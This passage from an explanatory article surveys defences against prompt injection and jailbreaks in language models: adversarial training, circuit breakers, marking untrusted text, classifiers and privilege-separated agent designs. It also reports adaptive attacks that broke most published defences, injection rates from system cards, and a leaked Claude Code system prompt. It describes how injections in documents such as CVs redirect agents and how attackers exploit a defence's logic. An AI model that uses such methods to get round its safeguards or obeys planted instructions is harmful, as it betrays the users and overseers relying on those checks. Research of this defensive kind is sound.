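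$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = P(\text{obeys} \mid x) \times P(\text{unblocked} \mid \text{obeys}, x) \times P(\text{able} \mid \text{obeys}, \text{unblocked}, x)$$

An adversarial instruction to send a harmful email succeeds only if the model obeys it, every filter lets it through, and the assistant is able to send the email. Training on attacks and marking untrusted text make the first condition less likely, classifiers make the second less likely, and limits on the assistant's tools make the third less likely. If the three probabilities were 10%, 5% and 20%, to use invented values, the chance of harm would be 0.1%. But in practice such probabilities are measured on wordings that someone has tested, while an attacker looks for a wording that makes all three high at once.

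### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, one program searches for prompts that make the model fail, and another adjusts the model's parameters so that those prompts stop working:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\max_{x \in A} L_\theta(q, x)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *q* for a task, *A* for the attacks the search can find, and *L* for a loss that is high when the attacker gets the output they want. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst of these attacks on the current model. Each change to the parameters may create new weaknesses, so the search has to start again after every round.

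Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed list of old attacks failed to protect them against new ones. Repeatedly searching for new attacks during training gave them meaningful protection, but only against the kind of attack the search covered.

OpenAI uses a language model called GPT-Red for the search. It sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again, much as a human tester would. OpenAI trained GPT-Red on the same scale as some of its largest post-training runs, and uses it in training the models it sells. The company credits this with a sixfold drop in failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct injection. (OpenAI calls an injection direct when a user tries to override the system prompt.)

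Google DeepMind (2025) used a similar method on its Gemini models. An automated attacker planted instructions in realistic documents to extract private information, and the company fine-tuned Gemini to ignore these instructions and continue with the user's request. It found that this lowered the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and others published in 2024, a year after GCG, change the model's internal vectors instead of its replies. Let *h*₀ be the original model's internal vector as it processes a harmful text, and *h* the vector for the same text in the model under training. The training program reduces

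$$\max(0, \cos(h_0, h))$$

where the cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If *h*₀ is (3, 4), moving *h* to (4, −3) brings the loss to zero. On harmless text, the program instead keeps *h* close to *h*₀, so that the model stays useful. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, it no longer reaches the internal state it would need to continue, and its output tends to become incoherent.

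The method targets the harmful output itself, so in theory it should work whatever the prompt. But Best-of-N jailbreaking and the search by Geisler and colleagues both got past it on many requests.

### Marking untrusted text

Other defences try to help the model tell instructions from data. With spotlighting, the recruiter's software adds markers to the CV before the model reads it, and the system prompt tells the model to read the marked text but not follow any instructions in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the recruiter's request after the CV, so that the last instruction in the input comes from the recruiter. Neither method requires training, and both add only a little text to the input.

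*StruQ* and *SecAlign* add training. StruQ fine-tunes a model on inputs with separate sections for instructions and data. Some of the data sections contain an injected instruction, and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses two answers to each such input. One answer, *y*⁺, does what the user asked, and the other, *y*⁻, does what the injection asked. Training increases

$$\log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

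StruQ's ordinary next-token loss only rewards the right answer, while SecAlign's objective also directly penalizes the wrong one. As with the instruction hierarchy, this training makes the model less likely to follow injected instructions but doesn't rule it out.

This training can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. *PromptArmor* (2025) leaves SecAlign out of its tests because models trained this way did poorly on AgentDojo even when nobody attacked them. The main reason was that they had become worse at following instructions. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks such as handling email, and some of the data it retrieves contains injected instructions. In *PromptArmor*'s tests, these injections succeeded 55% of the time when the agent had no defence.

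According to *AutoDojo* (2026), marking and reminders make it harder for an injection to pass as a legitimate instruction, but they do not change which text resembles an instruction. An attacker can therefore still write an injection that reads like a routine detail of the user's task.

### Filtering prompts and replies

Most filters are classifiers, which give each prompt or reply a score *s*. The software blocks the text if

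$$s > \tau$$

where τ is a threshold that the provider sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. Since attacks are rare, even a small error rate on harmless messages can matter. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 99% of attacks while wrongly blocking 0.1% of everything else. Of a million messages, it blocks 99 of the 100 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so some 91% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong.

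Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generates many example prompts and replies for each subject, and Anthropic trains one classifier on the prompts and another on the replies. The reply classifier can check a reply as the model writes it and stop it partway. Some newer classifiers use the model's internal vectors instead of its text. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to detect misuse for hacking, and also looks for misuse afterwards.

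Anthropic relies heavily on filters to decide who may use its models for what. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless cybersecurity work, because it wants a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1's safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

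Filters can also make up for a weaker model, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's model on requests for help with evading biological screening. With the separate classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused, but every version with the full set of safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the early version's failures, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. However, the test used a benchmark of requests, so it gives little idea of how well the safeguards would work against someone trying to get past both the model and the classifiers.

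### Limiting what a deceived assistant can do

Other defences are designed on the assumption that some injections will deceive the model. They draw on operating systems research by Provos and colleagues, who proposed splitting a program in two so that an attacker who took over the exposed part could not reach the rest. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), most system designs for AI agents apply this idea with two models. A privileged model chooses the actions and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but cannot act.

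*CaMeL*, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, belongs to this family. It separates control flow, meaning which steps the agent carries out, from data flow, meaning the values that pass between those steps. Suppose the recruiter asks an assistant with such a design to email an applicant the time of their interview, using the address in the CV:

| Step | What happens | What an instruction in the CV can change |
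|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The privileged model reads only the recruiter's request and writes a short program: find the address in the CV, look up the interview time, send the time to the address | Nothing |
| 2. Read | The quarantined model reads the CV and returns an address | The address |
| 3. Label | Ordinary software records that the address came from the CV | Nothing |
| 4. Check | Ordinary software applies the company's rules on what it may send to such an address | Nothing, except that the check now concerns a different address |
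| 5. Send | The email tool sends the interview time | Who receives the time |

At worst, the CV can cause the interview time to go to the wrong person. It can't add a step that forwards the recruiter's mailbox, because the program was complete before either model read the CV. The parameterised query works the same way, with the address in place of the applicant's name. The labels matter too, because without them a different task could send something confidential to an address an attacker supplied.

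*CARI* (2026) mentions several related designs. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity attach security labels to an agent's data and enforce rules about where each piece may go. Progent lets developers set precise limits on an agent's use of tools, and IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate compartments.

These designs can guarantee that certain actions will never happen, however persuasive the injection, but they can't support some useful tasks. *AutoDojo* notes that they need a clear specification of what the agent should do. If the recruiter asks the assistant to read an email and follow its instructions, the privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the steps are in the email. *AgentArmor* (2025) identifies the same limitation in designs that separate planning from execution. A developer can let the user approve each unplanned step, but people who see many such requests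 may stop reading them.

Limits on tools also don't stop attacks that only affect the text a model produces, such as a jailbreak or an instruction that changes the score the quarantined model gives a CV.

### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences by attacking them. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general search methods such as GCG without adapting them to the defence. Most had reported attack success rates near zero.

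The researchers built their attacks around a loop that proposes prompts, scores them and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. In another, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most successful prompts, imitating natural selection. They also used gradients to search for prompts and held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

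| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by gradient search | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Disrupts the internal vectors behind harmful text | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on marked data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains on marked data, with right and wrong answers | 96% |
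| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

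AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign had reported a rate of 2%. The rise from 2% to 96% means the earlier figure measured how familiar the attacks were rather than how well the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues also noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompting defences.

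Adaptive attacks can exploit the logic of a defence such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with an instruction only to summarise the data from the first run. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the action probably came from the data and not from the user. The defence fails if an injection works only in the first run. Some injections did so by luck, which was enough for a 76% attack success rate, and attackers who knew the design could write injections to do so deliberately.

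Combining defences helped less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If a model obeys 10% of injections and a classifier misses 5% of them, together they should let through 0.5%, assuming they fail independently. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past both the model and the classifiers, even with several classifiers combined. Many of the successful injections were not obviously malicious, so a classifier could have caught them only by blocking many more harmless texts. The researchers still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

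People did better than the automated attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the competition participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so a typical participant may not have been able to break every defence.

The study was designed to be a severe test. It gave attackers plenty of computing power, and the attack on the classifiers could use their confidence scores, which a real product might hide. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is better than the others. None of the twelve defences was a system design like CaMeL, where an attacker would need a fault in the software or its rules, not just persuasive text.

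In a more recent test, the Italian institute AI4I (2026) tried roughly 50,000 fixed attacks, such as ciphers and role-play, on each of several leading models. No more than 0.2% succeeded on any model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from a language model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites. These results concern harmful replies in general, not the most dangerous subjects, where providers add stronger filters.

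Benchmarks can go out of date for the same reason as defences. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum. *AutoDojo* tries to avoid this by using a language model to write new injections based on those that have worked best against a defence. Even then, a good score can show only that a particular attacker failed.

### Figures for deployed models

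Developers have begun to publish injection rates in system cards, the documents they release with new models. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's card of February 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) took those for Claude Fable 5 from the card of June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The result for GPT-6 Sol comes from Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Where OpenAI gives the share of attacks that failed, the table gives the share that succeeded:

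| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
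| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect injection, average | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The success of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the task. Attacks failed every time in a restricted coding environment but succeeded in most cases when the model was reading and clicking on a screen. Repeated attempts also raised the success rate. If every attempt had had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, the overall rate would have passed 99.9% after 36 attempts. The actual rate was still below 80% after 200, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the final rate, but attacks still succeeded more often than not.

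OpenAI's injection figures are averages over attempts, so they don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve. If each attempt on GPT-6 Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000. The true figures are probably lower because scenarios vary in difficulty, but those easiest to attack may be much less safe than the average suggests.

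Another reason for caution is that OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to make its models more resistant and to run the automated evaluations behind its internal injection scores. Part of the improvement from 3.77% to 0.21% may therefore reflect what the model has learned about GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI also had an outside firm, Gray Swan, test the model.

For jailbreaks, OpenAI included some attackers that were not used in training, and GPT-6 Astra improved on earlier models against these as well. The attackers could respond to the model's answers over several messages. If the attackers had *n* attempts, the model passed only if it avoided giving unsafe help in all *n*. This measure is the reverse of ASR@*N* and is much more informative than an average.

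OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's tests leave out the classifiers that protect the finished product, so they should understate its resistance. But the tests use a fixed set of prompts from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its past models, so a newer model would look better on them even if an attacker could find new prompts just as easily.

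Resistance does not always improve from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had declined in its November models and adjusted the point at which they refuse high-risk requests. In September, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside test of indirect injection, but it gave undesirable answers to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic had found no evidence of a highest-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

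Figures from different developers are rarely comparable. VentureBeat contrasts a robustness score of 0.963, for known attacks on one kind of product, with an attack success rate of 31.5% for a Claude model operating a web browser. The second figure is for single attempts by an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments, without Anthropic's safeguards. Differences between the tests may explain most of the gap between 31.5% and the 3.7% obtained by subtracting the robustness score from one, so the figures don't show that Claude was more than eight times as easy to attack. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to injection but gave no number.

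### Why are there so few recorded incidents?

Despite these success rates, public records contain few real attacks. On 4 August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, published a new list of the ten greatest risks in language model applications. Security practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row, but it would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone (Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

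OWASP argues that few clear cases reach a public database because companies work hard to stop injections, so the count understates the risk. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the threat. Comparing companies with strong and weak defences would be a better test, because if OWASP is right, the poorly defended ones should have had many more incidents.

Some of the gap probably comes from how people record incidents. They may file an injection under another heading, as with EchoLeak. An injection that leaks data may be recorded as a data leak, which OWASP lists as a separate risk and ranks second. Successful attacks may also go unnoticed, because the log shows an assistant using a tool it was allowed to use. Criminals may also have had easier ways to steal data, such as using stolen passwords, while few assistants had access to anything valuable.

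That last explanation would become less reassuring as companies give agents more power. Practitioners seem to expect this, since excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs) rose from sixth place to third. Like David C of the NCSC, OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually deceive the model, and to limit what it can do and where its output can go.

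Conversely, a reported jailbreak may turn out to be minor. In 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that some of the output had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information (SecurityWeek). It also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dispute is the familiar one about what a judge should count as success.

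A clearer case followed in November. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny published the system prompt and tool definitions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the day Fable 5.2 came out. The text was 953,659 characters long, about thirty times the length of the system prompt Anthropic had published. Learning a system prompt is much less serious than stealing a customer's data or getting instructions for a weapon. But anything in the model's input can affect its output, so an operator who needs to keep something from users should leave it out of the input.
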